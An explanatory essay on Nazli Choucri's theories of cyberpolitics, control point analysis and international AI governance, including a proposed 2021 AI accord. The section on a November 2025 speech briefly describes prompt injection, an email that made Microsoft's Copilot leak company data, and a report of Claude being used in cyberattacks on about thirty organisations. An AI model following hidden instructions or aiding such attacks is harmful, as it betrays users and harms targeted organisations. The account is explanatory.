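# Nazli Choucri on cyberpolitics and international AI governance

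## What does Choucri mean by cyberpolitics?

The political scientist Nazli Choucri uses "cyberpolitics" to mean the struggle, in and about cyberspace, over who gets what, when and how. Cyberspace here means the arena of interaction built on the internet: the hardware and protocols, the information that passes over them, and the people who use them. Choucri set out the idea in a 2012 book, developed it with the internet architect David Clark, and later helped draft an international accord on artificial intelligence. The underlying theory began in the late 1960s as an attempt to explain why states go to war.

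Choucri earned a first degree at the American University in Cairo and a doctorate at Stanford, taught for two years at Queen's University in Canada, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, becoming a full professor in 1978. Choucri's 2023 CV lists twelve books written or edited, on subjects including oil, population, the environment and pre-war Japan. From 2009 to 2014 Choucri led Explorations in Cyber International Relations, a joint MIT and Harvard project with funding from the US Department of Defense. The 2012 book came out midway through the project. Sources differ on Choucri's present post. A March 2026 paper from the Boston Global Forum, the non-profit that sponsored the AI accord, uses the title "Professor Emerita". MIT's catalogue entry for the Department of Political Science uses "Professor Post-Tenure of Political Science" and lists Choucri with the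 professors rather than the emeriti.

### Lateral pressure

Choucri developed the theory of lateral pressure with Robert North, a political scientist at Stanford. They published their first joint paper on international violence in 1969, and by 1972, in *Dynamics of international conflict*, they were drawing policy lessons from the theory.

*The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, a 2017 survey by Choucri and Gaurav Agarwal, uses "lateral pressure" to mean the tendency of states, firms and other bodies to extend their activities and influence past their established boundaries, whether for economic, military, scientific or religious reasons. In a country, this pressure comes from domestic conditions, which Choucri and North describe with three "master variables": population, technology and natural resources. More people need more food, fuel and materials. Better technology raises the amount each person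 uses and changes which materials are valuable. *Threats to sustainability* (Wils, Kamiya and Choucri, 1998) gives the example of Middle Eastern oil, which was worth practically nothing two centuries ago. If a country's own resources fall short of the demand, its people and government look for more abroad.

A state can often get what it wants by trade or bargaining, so expansion need not lead to war. But when several states expand at once and their spheres of influence collide, rivalry can turn to hostility, then to escalation and violence. Choucri and North first tested this argument statistically on the 45 years before the First World War, and Choucri later applied it to more than a century of Japanese history.

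Wils and colleagues wrote the core of the theory as an index:

LP = f(T × P / R)

LP is lateral pressure, T the level of technology, P population and R resources. The top of the fraction represents what a society needs and the bottom what it has. They then took the square root of each term, reasoning that every extra person or dollar should add a little less pressure than the one before, and let the pressure build up and drain away over time:

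yearly change in LP = (√T × √P / √R) − LP / 25

The 25 is the number of years, about a generation, that they allow a society to adapt to new conditions. In their model, a brief jump in population therefore has little effect, while decades of rapid growth add pressure faster than people can adjust.

The terms are hard to measure. Wils and colleagues used income per head for technology and land area for resources, because consistent world figures for a better measure of resources did not exist. Income per head multiplied by population is national income, so the index reduces to the square root of national income per square kilometre. The Netherlands in 1950, with 10 million people, an income of about $4,500 a head and 37,000 square kilometres of land, scores 1.10. The United States scores only 0.37, yet it went on to fight in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, along with several smaller conflicts.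 The index alone is a poor guide to who will fight, so the full model also has to include military force, which makes war more likely, and trade, which makes it less likely.

The authors ran that model for seven African and six rich Western countries. For civil conflict, they added a second index, internal tension, which is population density divided by technology. The simulations produced peace in Botswana and Zambia and repeated domestic violence in Rwanda and Burundi, matching the historical record. South Africa's wars appeared only after the authors raised the effect of military force from its default of 0.5 to 3 and tripled the growth of internal tension. They had also chosen the default settings to reproduce past conflicts in as many countries as possible. The matches therefore show that the theory can be made to fit history, but they do little to test whether it predicts anything.

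The definition applies easily to the internet because it already covers firms and scientific or commercial expansion, but the index does not apply because cyberspace has no land area to divide by.

### From low politics to high politics

Choucri's main claim in *Cyberpolitics in international relations* (2012) is that cyberspace has moved from "low politics" to "high politics". Scholars of international relations use "low politics" for the routine decisions and background conditions of public life, and "high politics" for national security, core institutions and decisions on which a government's survival may depend. Cyberspace was once a matter for engineers and regulators, but now affects borders, diplomacy and defence.

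In *Cyberpolitics in international relations*, an article that condenses the book of the same title, Choucri (2013) describes the move as cumulative. No government has to decide on it. Ordinary activity builds up until it disturbs an arrangement that powerful people care about, and they then start to treat the activity as political.

In a short question-and-answer piece, Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Nazli Choucri*, Choucri defines cyberpolitics by joining two things. The first is the ordinary human contest for power and influence, over "who gets what, when, and how," a phrase the American political scientist Harold Lasswell used in 1936 to define politics in general. The second is a constructed arena with its own ways of working. On this definition, cyberpolitics includes fights that people conduct through the network, such as leaking documents or sabotaging a factory, and fights about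 the network itself, such as who should run the system of internet addresses.

Choucri names seven features that make the arena different, and each one challenges an assumption about sovereign states in theories of international relations.

| Feature | What changes in cyberspace | The assumption it upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Temporality | Actions take effect almost instantly | Governments have time to consult, signal and negotiate |
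| Physicality | Location and distance matter much less | Territory protects a state, and power weakens with distance |
| Permeation | Activity passes through borders and jurisdictions | A state controls what enters its territory |
| Fluidity | Networks and actors keep changing shape | The players and their relative strength stay stable long enough to assess |
| Participation | Political expression and activism become cheap | Governments speak for their people in world politics |
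| Attribution | Actors can hide who they are | A state knows who attacked it, and so can deter or retaliate |
| Accountability | Actors escape the usual means of holding them responsible | Some government answers for what happens on its soil |

Some of these features have held up better than others. Physicality and permeation were overstated even at the time. In January 2011 the Egyptian government took nearly the whole country offline within hours by giving orders to a handful of internet providers. Cables, exchanges and data centres all stand on some state's territory, and a government can exert control over them if it is willing to accept the consequences. The claim about attribution has weakened too. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers by name for hacking American companies, which shows that investigators can sometimes identify an attacker precisely, given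 time. But no court has tried the officers. Choucri was right to separate accountability from attribution, because an attacker can be identified and still not be held accountable.

### Four levels of analysis

In 1959 the theorist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images", based on whether the cause lay in human beings, the make-up of states or the international system. Choucri adopts these three levels and adds a fourth from North, the global system, which includes the natural environment as well as every kind of actor. The book covers the levels in order.

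At the level of the individual, cyberpolitics concerns access to the internet and the power it gives to people who may be anonymous. The book's prominent case is the Arab revolts of 2011, in which protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media to organise and to get pictures past state broadcasters. It is unclear how much this affected the outcome. Revolts also broke out in Libya and Yemen, where only a small minority of people were online, so widespread internet access cannot have been necessary for mass protest.

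In the book, states use cyberspace to provide public services and also try to regulate it, with tools made for physical territory. The case of WikiLeaks, a small group that publishes secret documents and has no territory or army, shows how poorly those tools can work. In November 2010 it began to release about 250,000 American diplomatic cables that a soldier had copied. The American government could prosecute the soldier but could not get the cables back. Payment firms put more immediate pressure on WikiLeaks when they stopped processing its donations.

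Two cases belong to the international system: Stuxnet and the management of the internet. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. For Choucri it is an example of leverage across domains, in which an actor uses cyberspace to gain ground in a dispute about something else, here nuclear weapons. The internet is managed mostly by private bodies, chiefly the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names and addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards. Choucri calls their power unprecedented and unexpected, and reports "significant push back" over their legitimacy from older intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

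At the global level, Choucri compares cyberspace with the natural environment. People everywhere depend on both, and what one country does to either affects other countries. The comparison connects the book to Choucri's earlier work on sustainable development, and Choucri expects the two policy fields to converge gradually.

Each of the established theories of international relations explains part of cyberpolitics. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because there is no higher authority above them. They can easily explain Stuxnet and the growth of military cyber units, but find it harder to explain WikiLeaks or a private corporation's coordination of an asset that every state relies on. Institutional theorists study how states create rules and organisations to make cooperation easier. Their work helps explain why governments seek common norms for cyberspace and share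 warnings about attacks, but they mostly expect states to build the institutions, and engineers and private bodies built most of these before governments became involved. Constructivists hold that what states want depends on shared ideas and identities. This helps explain how protest spread from one Arab country to the next, and why ICANN and the ITU are in dispute, which is largely over who has the right to govern. Constructivism is less useful for identifying who has the power to switch off a network.

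### Four futures

Choucri's book considers several possible futures for cyberspace rather than predicting one. They differ in whether states or private bodies hold authority over it, and in whether conflict or cooperation prevails there.

| | Conflict prevails | Cooperation prevails |
|---|---|---|
| **States hold authority** | **Garrison state:** governments police and fortify their own parts of the network and treat cyberspace mainly as a security problem | **Cyber grand bargain:** governments negotiate a broad agreement on how to run cyberspace and how to behave in it |
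| **Private bodies hold authority** | **Cyber anarchy:** companies, criminals and activists pursue their own ends, and no one is able to restrain them | **Global cyber commons:** non-state bodies look after the network as a shared resource under rules that users accept |

"Garrison state" is another of Lasswell's terms, from a 1941 essay about societies in which specialists in violence come to dominate. Choucri's grid makes it easy to see what people disagree about in debates over internet governance. For example, someone who wants a treaty and someone who wants to leave governance to engineers may both want cooperation and disagree only about who should be in charge.

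The vertical axis is the weaker one, because states often act through private and technical bodies. Soon after publication, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, indicated that the agency may have deliberately given the American standards institute a flawed random-number algorithm. The flaw would have given the agency a way into encryption used worldwide. If the account is right, the agency exercised state power through what looked like ordinary technical standard-setting, and the grid has no obvious place for such a case.

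### The evidence, and a prediction

Mark Thomas (2013), then an economics student at Harvard, reviewed the book for the *International Public Management Review*. Thomas found it "thorough and convincing" as a framework but much less satisfying as an empirical study. The objection is that Choucri uses lateral pressure theory to sort countries into profiles but does not use them to analyse trends in cyberpolitics. The six profiles are based on how the three master variables rank in each country. A Profile 1 country, for example, has more resources than population and more population than technology. Since people, dollars and square kilometres have no common unit, ranking them requires a common scale, such as each country's share of the world total. The fourth chapter gives figures for each profile, including income per head and life expectancy, and the analysis of trends relies on these secondary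 measures instead of the profiles. Choucri finds, for example, that effective online government is associated with higher income per head but not with political stability.

Thomas's complaint is fair, and it limits what the book can establish. Almost any theory would predict a correlation between income and online government, since rich states can afford better websites. To support lateral pressure theory in particular, Choucri would have to show that countries with different profiles behave differently in cyberspace even at similar levels of income. Thomas also observes that the book avoids strong conclusions and mainly identifies areas for others to research. In the Exploring Geopolitics piece, Choucri similarly calls the book a baseline for a field that had not yet agreed on what counted as data.

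Choucri's one checkable expectation was that discontent with an internet centred on the United States would grow. Thomas, writing in the year of the Snowden leaks, already saw signs of this. Brazil had begun to move its citizens' data out of American reach, and some experts feared that the internet would break up.

Later events only partly matched Choucri's expectations. Brazil's legislators dropped a proposal to make companies store data inside the country before they passed their internet law in 2014. In October 2016 the US Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire, which ended the American government's formal oversight of the domain name system. Choucri had expected that some government would eventually press the United States to give up such a power, and this was a step in that direction. But the oversight went to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, civil society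 groups and governments, not to the ITU. In *Power and governance in the age of AI* (2024), Choucri concludes that states have pushed back with new rules and adapted laws, that this has not been enough, and that large technology companies now fill the vacuum. This is Choucri's own reading, not an independent measurement, though the ICANN settlement is consistent with it. Many of the largest of those companies are American, and the internet is still centred on the United States.

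## How did the argument extend from the internet to AI?

Choucri's 2012 book explained why cyberspace mattered to states but left open the question of who controls it. Choucri took up that question with David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had been a leader in the internet's design since the 1970s. In *International relations in the cyber age* (2019; print edition dated 2018), they argued that governments keep falling behind the technology, and they offered a method for finding out who has power over it. When Choucri turned to AI policy around 2020, she kept the argument about governments falling behind but mostly left out the method.

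### The co-evolution dilemma

The book's subtitle is *The Co-Evolution Dilemma*. The argument behind it runs roughly like this:

1. Cyberspace and international relations now shape each other. Online activity affects national security, and rivalry between states affects how the internet develops.
2. They work by different rules. States divide authority by territory and deal with each other through law, custom and diplomacy. The internet carries data across borders, and private operators run most of it.
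3. The internet changes much faster than the tools for regulating it.
4. So online practice will keep colliding with the older arrangements between states, and governments will often meet each collision with rules that suit an earlier version of the network.

In *Integrating cyberspace and international relations*, Choucri and Clark (2012) first presented this as a gap in theory, because scholars lacked the concepts to identify the collisions, let alone model them. In *Who controls cyberspace?*, Choucri and Clark (2013) called the collisions inevitable and argued that governments could not limit the damage until they knew who controlled the places where the two systems meet.

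It is a dilemma because a government that regulates early has to guess what the technology will become, while one that waits has to change something companies and users already depend on. The British scholar David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in 1980. Choucri and Clark add the international side, where dozens of governments face the choice at once and no authority above them can settle it.

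The third premise is too broad. Applications and online habits do change faster than the law, but the protocols underneath them often don't. Engineers published the first specification for IPv6, the current system of internet addresses, in 1995, and thirty years later only around half of Google's users connected with it. The European Union proposed, passed and began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation in six years.

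Choucri and Clark also connect the dilemma to a shift in power, in which digital interactions let weaker actors influence or threaten stronger ones, including states. A difference in speed does not imply this shift, because slow regulation helps whoever can move quickly, whether a small group of activists or one of the richest companies in the world. Choucri's 2024 conclusion that large technology companies now fill the vacuum fits the example of the rich company better.

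### Layers and levels

A grid is used to find where the two systems meet. Its rows are the layers of the internet, and its columns are the four levels of analysis from the first book, from the individual to the global system. *The Final Report* on the MIT and Harvard project (Choucri, 2015) lists four layers. The physical layer consists of cables, routers and other machines. Above it, the logical layer contains the protocols and addresses that let the machines work together. The information layer is the content, and the user layer covers everyone who uses the network, whatever their role. For each cell, a researcher asks who acts there, in what role, what they do and what they want.

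Undersea cables, for example, belong to the physical layer but matter at several levels. They carry about 95 per cent of American international internet and phone traffic, including diplomatic and military orders, so they are a security concern for the state. Many also run close together near the Suez Canal, so an accident or attack in Egypt can disrupt traffic between other countries.

The grid is less reliable for classifying events, because two researchers could easily fill it in differently. The project reworked case studies from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and sorted past cyber conflicts by the layer that the attacker targeted. Markus Hess, a West German who broke into American military computers in the 1980s and sold what he found to the KGB, appears under "physical" because the stolen data sat on hardware. Another espionage case, involving Dutch and British hackers,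 appears under "information" because the hackers did not seem to attack the infrastructure. But all stolen data sits on hardware, so the reasoning in the first case would put every data theft in the physical layer.

### Control point analysis

The grid locates the actors, and control point analysis is a way to work out what each of them can do. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, observes that governments rarely shape the internet directly. They pass laws, buy equipment, fund research and join standards bodies, and these measures influence the companies and engineers who run the network. Clark therefore asks who directly controls the internet today, what options for control they have, and how others can influence them.

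The method takes an ordinary request and breaks it into steps. Choucri gives creating a web page, searching the web and retrieving information as examples, and includes a map of the control points for retrieving a page in China. For a page on a secure site, the main steps and the actors who control them are these:

| Step | Who holds control | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a browser | Makers of the device, operating system and browser | Refuse to load a site, or warn the user away |
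| The device connects to the internet | Access provider | Cut off, slow down or record the connection |
| The user searches for the page | Search engine | Leave the page out or rank it low |
| The browser looks up the site's numerical address | Operator of the look-up server, and the registry that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com | Give a false address, or none |
| The request travels to the site | Network operators, including those at national borders | Drop or divert the traffic |
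| The browser checks that the site is genuine | Certificate authority, which vouches for the site, and browser maker, which decides which authorities to trust | Refuse to vouch, or vouch for an impostor |
| The site sends the page | Site owner and hosting company | Change the page or take it down |

No government has to appear in the middle column. To stop people reading the page, a government must own one of these actors, give it orders or tamper with its equipment. Its options depend on where the actor is and what local law allows.

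Choucri reports that the United States and China differ in their policies and mechanisms of control, and that the method also showed how Google exerts its own influence. Cases from outside the study show that the differences can be large.

China relies heavily on the networks at its border. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, China's national firewall exchanges routing information with the border routers of all Chinese internet providers and sends them false routes, so traffic to a blacklisted address goes nowhere. This stops only outgoing traffic, but that is enough to block a site because loading a page requires traffic in both directions. The firewall also injects false answers to address look-ups, and it inspects traffic for sensitive keywords and can break a connection by sending a reset signal.

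The American government seldom orders providers to block foreign sites, but it has unusual power over domain names because Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the registry for .com. In February 2012 federal prosecutors used a warrant to take over bodog.com, a gambling site whose Canadian founder had registered the name through a Canadian company. They could do this regardless of where the founder and registrar were, because the registry was in the United States.

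Google has products at several of the steps, including a browser, a phone operating system, a search engine and an address look-up service. In 2015 an Egyptian company issued unauthorised certificates for Google's sites, using authority it had received from the China Internet Network Information Center, a Chinese state body. In response, Google made its Chrome browser stop trusting the Chinese body's certificates. A private company could thus penalise an arm of the Chinese state at one control point, but it could do nothing at the border, where the firewall was blocking most of Google's services.

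In MIT News' *Modeling cyberspace control worldwide*, Choucri said the picture that emerged was far more complex than expected. It also clashed with Choucri's understanding of how power works, because the lower parts of the internet's hierarchy largely run themselves. A theory that begins with states would leave out Verisign and probably the people who maintain a browser's list of trusted authorities.

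Each map also describes a single point in time. In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began sending its American users' address look-ups to Cloudflare by default instead of to their access providers. This shifted control of the fourth row of the table without any government deciding that it should. If Choucri and Clark are right about the pace of change, researchers will have to redo the analysis every few years.

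### Limits of the theory

Control point analysis owes little to lateral pressure, Choucri's earlier theory. It doesn't depend on population, technology or resources, so a reader could reject the theory entirely and still use the method. In *International Relations in the Cyber Age*, lecture slides for an MIT course, Choucri (2015) linked the two by suggesting that a new economic sphere can give a growing country room to expand without fighting its neighbours. That is a plausible way to think about cyberspace, but it doesn't help determine who controls an address look-up.

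Another limit of control point analysis is that it identifies possible interventions but doesn't show whether they work. An actor that controls a step may still lack the power to get the result it wants. A 2013 working paper by Mina Rady, part of the MIT and Harvard project's own research and summarised by Choucri, examined how people in Egypt and Iran used Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, to get round their governments' blocks. Each government held the control point, but for a time people were able to get past it.

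Talks at the United Nations offer a rough test of the co-evolution dilemma. In a 2012 article that Choucri summarises, Roger Hurwitz, a researcher on the project, warned that states were still far from agreeing on rules for behaviour online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Its successor failed to reach agreement in 2017. States agreed on broad principles, but they did so slowly and left compliance voluntary, which mostly supports Choucri and Clark.

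### Choucri on AI

Choucri's writing on AI starts from how little anyone knows about AI. She wrote a policy brief for the 2020 Riga Conference, an annual security meeting in Latvia, with Nguyen Anh Tuan, a co-founder of the Boston Global Forum, and the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg. They argued that AI had moved from carrying out human instructions to replicating, outperforming and "transcending" humans. This, they wrote, had created a world of "known unknowns and unknown unknowns", with the potential for "a total loss of human control".

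The brief does not explain how people would lose control, which could happen in at least two quite different ways. An AI system might pursue a goal that its makers never intended. Or governments and companies might gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, even if every system worked as designed. Technical research might prevent the first, while the second calls for limits on what institutions delegate. Choucri repeats the warning in nearly the same words in *Framework for AI Global Accord*, a set of selections from the 2021 draft accord, without saying which kind of loss she means.

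Choucri is more specific about regulation in the 2021 text, writing that technology is growing much faster than regulation everywhere, and most certainly at the international level. This repeats the third premise of the co-evolution dilemma, but Choucri adds that rules should not change as fast as technology, because "that would create chaos". Choucri does not explain why. One likely reason is that companies could not plan around rules that changed every few months, and courts could not build up a body of decisions on them. The problem would be worse for a treaty, since each change might need every member's consent.

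If so, the gap between rules and technology is partly deliberate, and governments cannot aim to close it. They can instead settle slow-moving matters in law, such as who is liable for harm, and leave technical thresholds to a body that can revise them quickly. Collingridge's problem arises here too, and Choucri favors acting early. She wanted states to act before their disagreements hardened into "lines in the sand", and asked whether nuclear power or climate change was the better precedent.

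### The November 2025 speech

On 4 November 2025, Choucri discussed AI in more depth in a speech at a Boston Global Forum conference at Harvard. The Forum's *Governance, Security, and Alignment* (2025) admiringly paraphrases most of the speech and quotes only a few phrases, so some of the emphasis may be the Forum's.

Choucri began by separating "AI for governance", the use of AI in running a state, from "governance of AI", the rules that AI itself should follow. According to the Forum, Choucri thought the first was advancing quickly and in many ways effectively. The second was much harder, because governments and large technology companies want different things and there is no agreement on who should set the rules. The two overlap when a state uses automated systems on its own citizens, since the state should then enforce rules that it might itself break. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which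 used much simpler automation than AI, shows the danger. From 2015 the government used averaged income data to calculate welfare debts, and it wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people before dropping the method in 2019.

Choucri called cybersecurity the "elephant in the room". The argument is that people understand how AI can improve cybersecurity but know far less about how attackers can compromise AI. The Boston Global Forum describes this problem as under-analysed and under-addressed. The claim that it is under-analysed is doubtful, because researchers have studied attacks on machine learning for well over a decade. For language models, they have concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes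 security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

The term "under-addressed" is easier to defend. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the underlying weakness remained because language models do not reliably distinguish the text they read from the instructions they should follow.

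Choucri then reported a surprising result from recent MIT research on digital harms, that human malice is real but is not the main source of harm. Large-scale harm, she said, comes increasingly from automated processes and from the way computation amplifies risks. The Boston Global Forum gives no title or author for the research, which makes the claim hard to assess. Robodebt would support it, since the scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people without anyone intending to. But many cases involve both malice and automation, so the result depends largely on how the researchers classified them. Nine days after the speech, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the attack.

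The distinction has practical consequences, some of which the Forum mentions. Criminal law can deal with malicious people, at least when the police can find them, but liability rules and insurance are better suited to harm that nobody intended.

Choucri then argued that ethics matters, but that the central task is alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that solving it would resolve "a major dilemma". This is a narrower goal than many researchers have in mind. In a 2020 paper on AI and values, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished aligning a system with a person's intentions from aligning it with the person's interests or with moral values. A system that carries out its user's intentions will also help a user who intends harm. Choucri's hope for alignment therefore depends on the previous claim, that malicious people cause only a small share of the harm. If that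 is true, obedient systems would remove most of the harm. If malicious people cause a large share, alignment with intention could make matters worse, and ethical limits on what a system will do become more important than Choucri suggests.

The same difficulty applies between states. Two rival governments could each have AI that does exactly what they intend and still be rivals. Choucri ended the speech by saying, "One of the greatest dilemmas now is AI geopolitics", but did not develop the point. This subject received the least attention in the speech, although it was the one closest to Choucri's own field.

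### How much of the cyber theory applies to AI?

The speech and the earlier policy texts argue mainly from principles and do not break AI down into control points. Applying the method to AI is therefore an inference from the work with Clark, but the method suits the early stages of AI production well. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A few firms own the largest data centres. Developers decide whether to keep a model on their own servers or publish its weights, the numbers learned in training. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China by putting legal pressure on companies within its reach, much as it had done to take over the gambling site.

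Developers have less control over an AI model once they publish its weights. While the model stays on their servers, they can refuse a user or withdraw the model. After publication, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run the weights, and the developers cannot recall them. The American government had the same problem with its diplomatic cables once WikiLeaks held copies.

The premise about speed also applies to AI, with the same correction as for the internet. Developers release new models every few months, but a chip factory takes years to build, so governments have more time to write rules for hardware than for software.

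Choucri and Clark's claim that technology strengthens the weak applies only partly to AI. Using an AI model is cheap, so a small group can now attempt work that once needed a large staff, but training a leading model is extremely expensive, which favours a few companies and the states that host them. Lateral pressure may describe AI better than it described the internet, since AI needs electricity, land and chips, and companies that run short at home look for them abroad. But this is only an analogy, and nobody could use the old index to calculate lateral pressure for AI.

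Control point analysis assumes that whoever controls a step decides what happens there, and this assumption is the poorest fit for AI. A router drops a request because someone configured it to. An AI developer can control the chips, the training and the access to a model, but the model may still act in ways that the developer did not intend and cannot fully explain. Choucri's remarks on alignment address this problem, which the theory from the internet years does not account for.

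## What would the proposed international accord on AI require?

The accord that Choucri presented in April 2021 would commit governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals to common rules for AI and leave each country to implement them. It is an eighteen-page framework rather than a finished treaty. Much of it comes from three earlier texts that Choucri wrote with others for the Boston Global Forum.

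### The Boston Global Forum and AI World Society

Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts who ran for president in 1988, founded the Boston Global Forum in 2012 with Nguyen, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch, according to the Forum's *Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7* (2025). Nguyen had earlier founded VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site. The Forum holds conferences, gives awards to politicians and scientists, and publishes policy proposals. In November 2017 its sister organisation, the Michael Dukakis Institute, started AI World Society, a project to write norms for AI and persuade governments and companies to adopt them.

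Choucri sits on the Forum's board and has helped write AI World Society's proposals since 2018. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence International Accord* (2021), the programme for the April 2021 event, also lists her on the "Board of Leaders" of AIWS City, a planned virtual city where the project would test its ideas.

Outside accounts of the Forum are rare. Weldon's *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking* (2025), a trade-press profile, includes Nguyen's description of partnerships with G7 nations and the United Nations, but quotes only people from the Forum. The Forum's partner for the accord was United Nations Academic Impact, a programme that universities can join for free. That partnership does not mean that any UN member state supports the accord.

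### Four texts in a year

The first version of the proposal, *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), came out on 5 May 2020 with seven authors. It drew on the eighteenth-century idea of a social contract, an agreement among members of a society to cooperate for their common benefit. Choucri and her colleagues compared their contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers on different networks exchange data, because it would give governments a common platform for dealing with one another. The comparison is too generous, because a government that ignores a social contract loses nothing unless others penalise it, while an operator that refuses to use TCP/IP cannot connect to the internet. Choucri and her colleagues wanted a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance to enforce the contract, with the United States, Canada, Britain,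 Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan as its first members.

By 9 September 2020 the document had ten signatories. The newcomers were Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia; Vint Cerf of Google, who co-designed TCP/IP; Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina; and Rotenberg. In *Social Contract for the AI Age*, Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues (2020) kept the alliance but no longer named its members. The Boston Global Forum's later history, *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age (2019–2020)* (2025), is unreliable on dates, since it presents the contract as the result of a meeting on 16–18 September 2020, a week after the date on the contract itself.

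Choucri, Nguyen and Rotenberg reorganised the argument in their brief for the Riga Conference around the questions of what, why, who and how. They also proposed an index that would rate the 25 largest economies on about a dozen questions. These included whether a country had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and whether the public could take part in making AI policy.

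Choucri presented the accord on 28 April 2021. It appeared as a chapter in Nguyen's *Remaking the World* (2021), and MIT's political science department issued it in July 2022 as Working Paper 2022-8, *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

Choucri is the only named author of the accord, but much of it is joint work. The four questions and three of the principles come from the Riga brief in nearly the same words, and most of the duties come from the Social Contract. The parts that first appear under Choucri's name alone include the preamble, the principle of ethics, the legal models, the scientific committee, the certification of AI assistants and the closing discussion of precedents.

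### Five centres of power

The Social Contract aimed to balance power among five groups. Choucri kept most of the groups' duties in the accord but changed some important details.

| Centre of power | Social Contract, September 2020 | Accord, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Rights to privacy, education, control of their data and access to any website; no hacking, disinformation or online hate | Rights concerning data, the internet, education and AI policy, and a right to avoid "digital damages"; no malware or misinformation |
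| Governments | Use AI in ways that others can audit, pass laws so that AI benefits society, provide a safety net | Apply international AI norms, educate all citizens, create incentives for responsible use |
| Businesses | Allow independent audits, adopt common standards with penalties, and receive incentives to trade only with those who uphold the contract | Same audits and standards, plus support for "sanction-systems"; no trade incentive |
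| Civil society | Monitor governments and firms, help write the rules, set up data cooperatives | Monitor governments and firms, support data cooperatives |
| AI assistants | Help people comply with standards, and exchange "mutual support and supervision" with the other centres, under the control of their users | No longer a separate centre; assistants need certification |

AI assistants are an odd party to a contract, because a party has to be able to consent to the terms and be held responsible for breaking them. In 2020 an assistant was a product like Alexa, whose maker could change its behaviour at any time. The best argument for including assistants is that software advising millions of people can influence those people in ways neither they nor their government chose, so it needs its own rules. Certification would provide such rules without treating software as a member of society.

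Two other provisions fit badly with the contract's promise of dignity and privacy. Governments would reward citizens for doing good work for society with credit they could exchange for money, products or services. An international system would evaluate individuals, governments and companies on their contribution to common norms. Together these provisions come close to social scoring. In a speech that Nguyen reprints, Stavros Lambrinidis, then the EU's ambassador to the United States, told the April 2021 event that the European Commission wanted to ban social scoring. Choucri narrowed the provision in the accord, which would monitor AI's performance rather than people's behavior.

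The signatories also called for a UN convention on AI and a specialised UN agency, with the Democratic Alliance as the enforcer. China or Vietnam could join the convention but would have to accept enforcement by an alliance they could not join. Choucri's accord drops the agency and makes a "World Alliance" the enforcer. P. S. Raghavan, a former Indian ambassador, argued for wide membership in his comments on the draft, *Indian Ambassador Raghavan speaking at the AI International Accord Conference* (2021), because countries left outside would have no incentive to refrain from using AI against the rest. He thought membership should depend on a country's willingness to follow the rules, whatever its system of government.

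States that joined the accord would have to "recognize" the Social Contract, which includes a right to visit any website without restriction. China could not honour that right and keep its national firewall, a conflict Choucri did not work through.

### Principles, models and support

Choucri describes the accord as an inclusive agreement about relations among people, governments and other bodies. Its purpose is to reach agreement on common concerns and manage threats fairly. It covers citizens, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators and ethicists, and it starts from principles of fairness, accountability, precaution and ethics.

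Fairness and ethics are too broad to settle a dispute. Choucri accepts that cultures have different ethical systems and wants to build on what they share, but gives no example of a shared rule. Accountability applies to private as well as public decisions, which matters because companies make most decisions about AI.

Precaution could matter most, since it applies when nobody knows how dangerous something is, which is how Choucri describes AI. Governments have used the principle in environmental policy to justify restrictions before the science is settled. Choucri's version is milder; she writes that it "does not push for regulation" and only supports exploring the unknown with care. She also leaves open whether a developer must show that a system is safe before releasing it, or a regulator must show that it is dangerous. Her preamble suggests the burden is on the developer, since it requires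 all advances in AI to adhere to the principle, but her closing note suggests it is on the regulator by warning against any initiative that seems to dampen innovation or markets.

Choucri chose the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as legal models. Countries that join the Budapest Convention must criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer system and help each other's police with evidence. Under the GDPR, national regulators can fine companies, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce both, as Choucri wants for AI, but the two laws first define what counts as a violation.

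The accord has no comparable definitions and no list of forbidden uses of AI. Its most specific prohibition applies to individuals, who must not use malware or spread misinformation. Yet Nguyen promises in the book's introduction that the accord would "prohibit destructive uses" of AI. The 2021 accord does not mention weapons, although in 2018 Choucri and seven co-authors wanted the G7 to ban autonomous weapons and the UN to pursue an "AI Peace Treaty" similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

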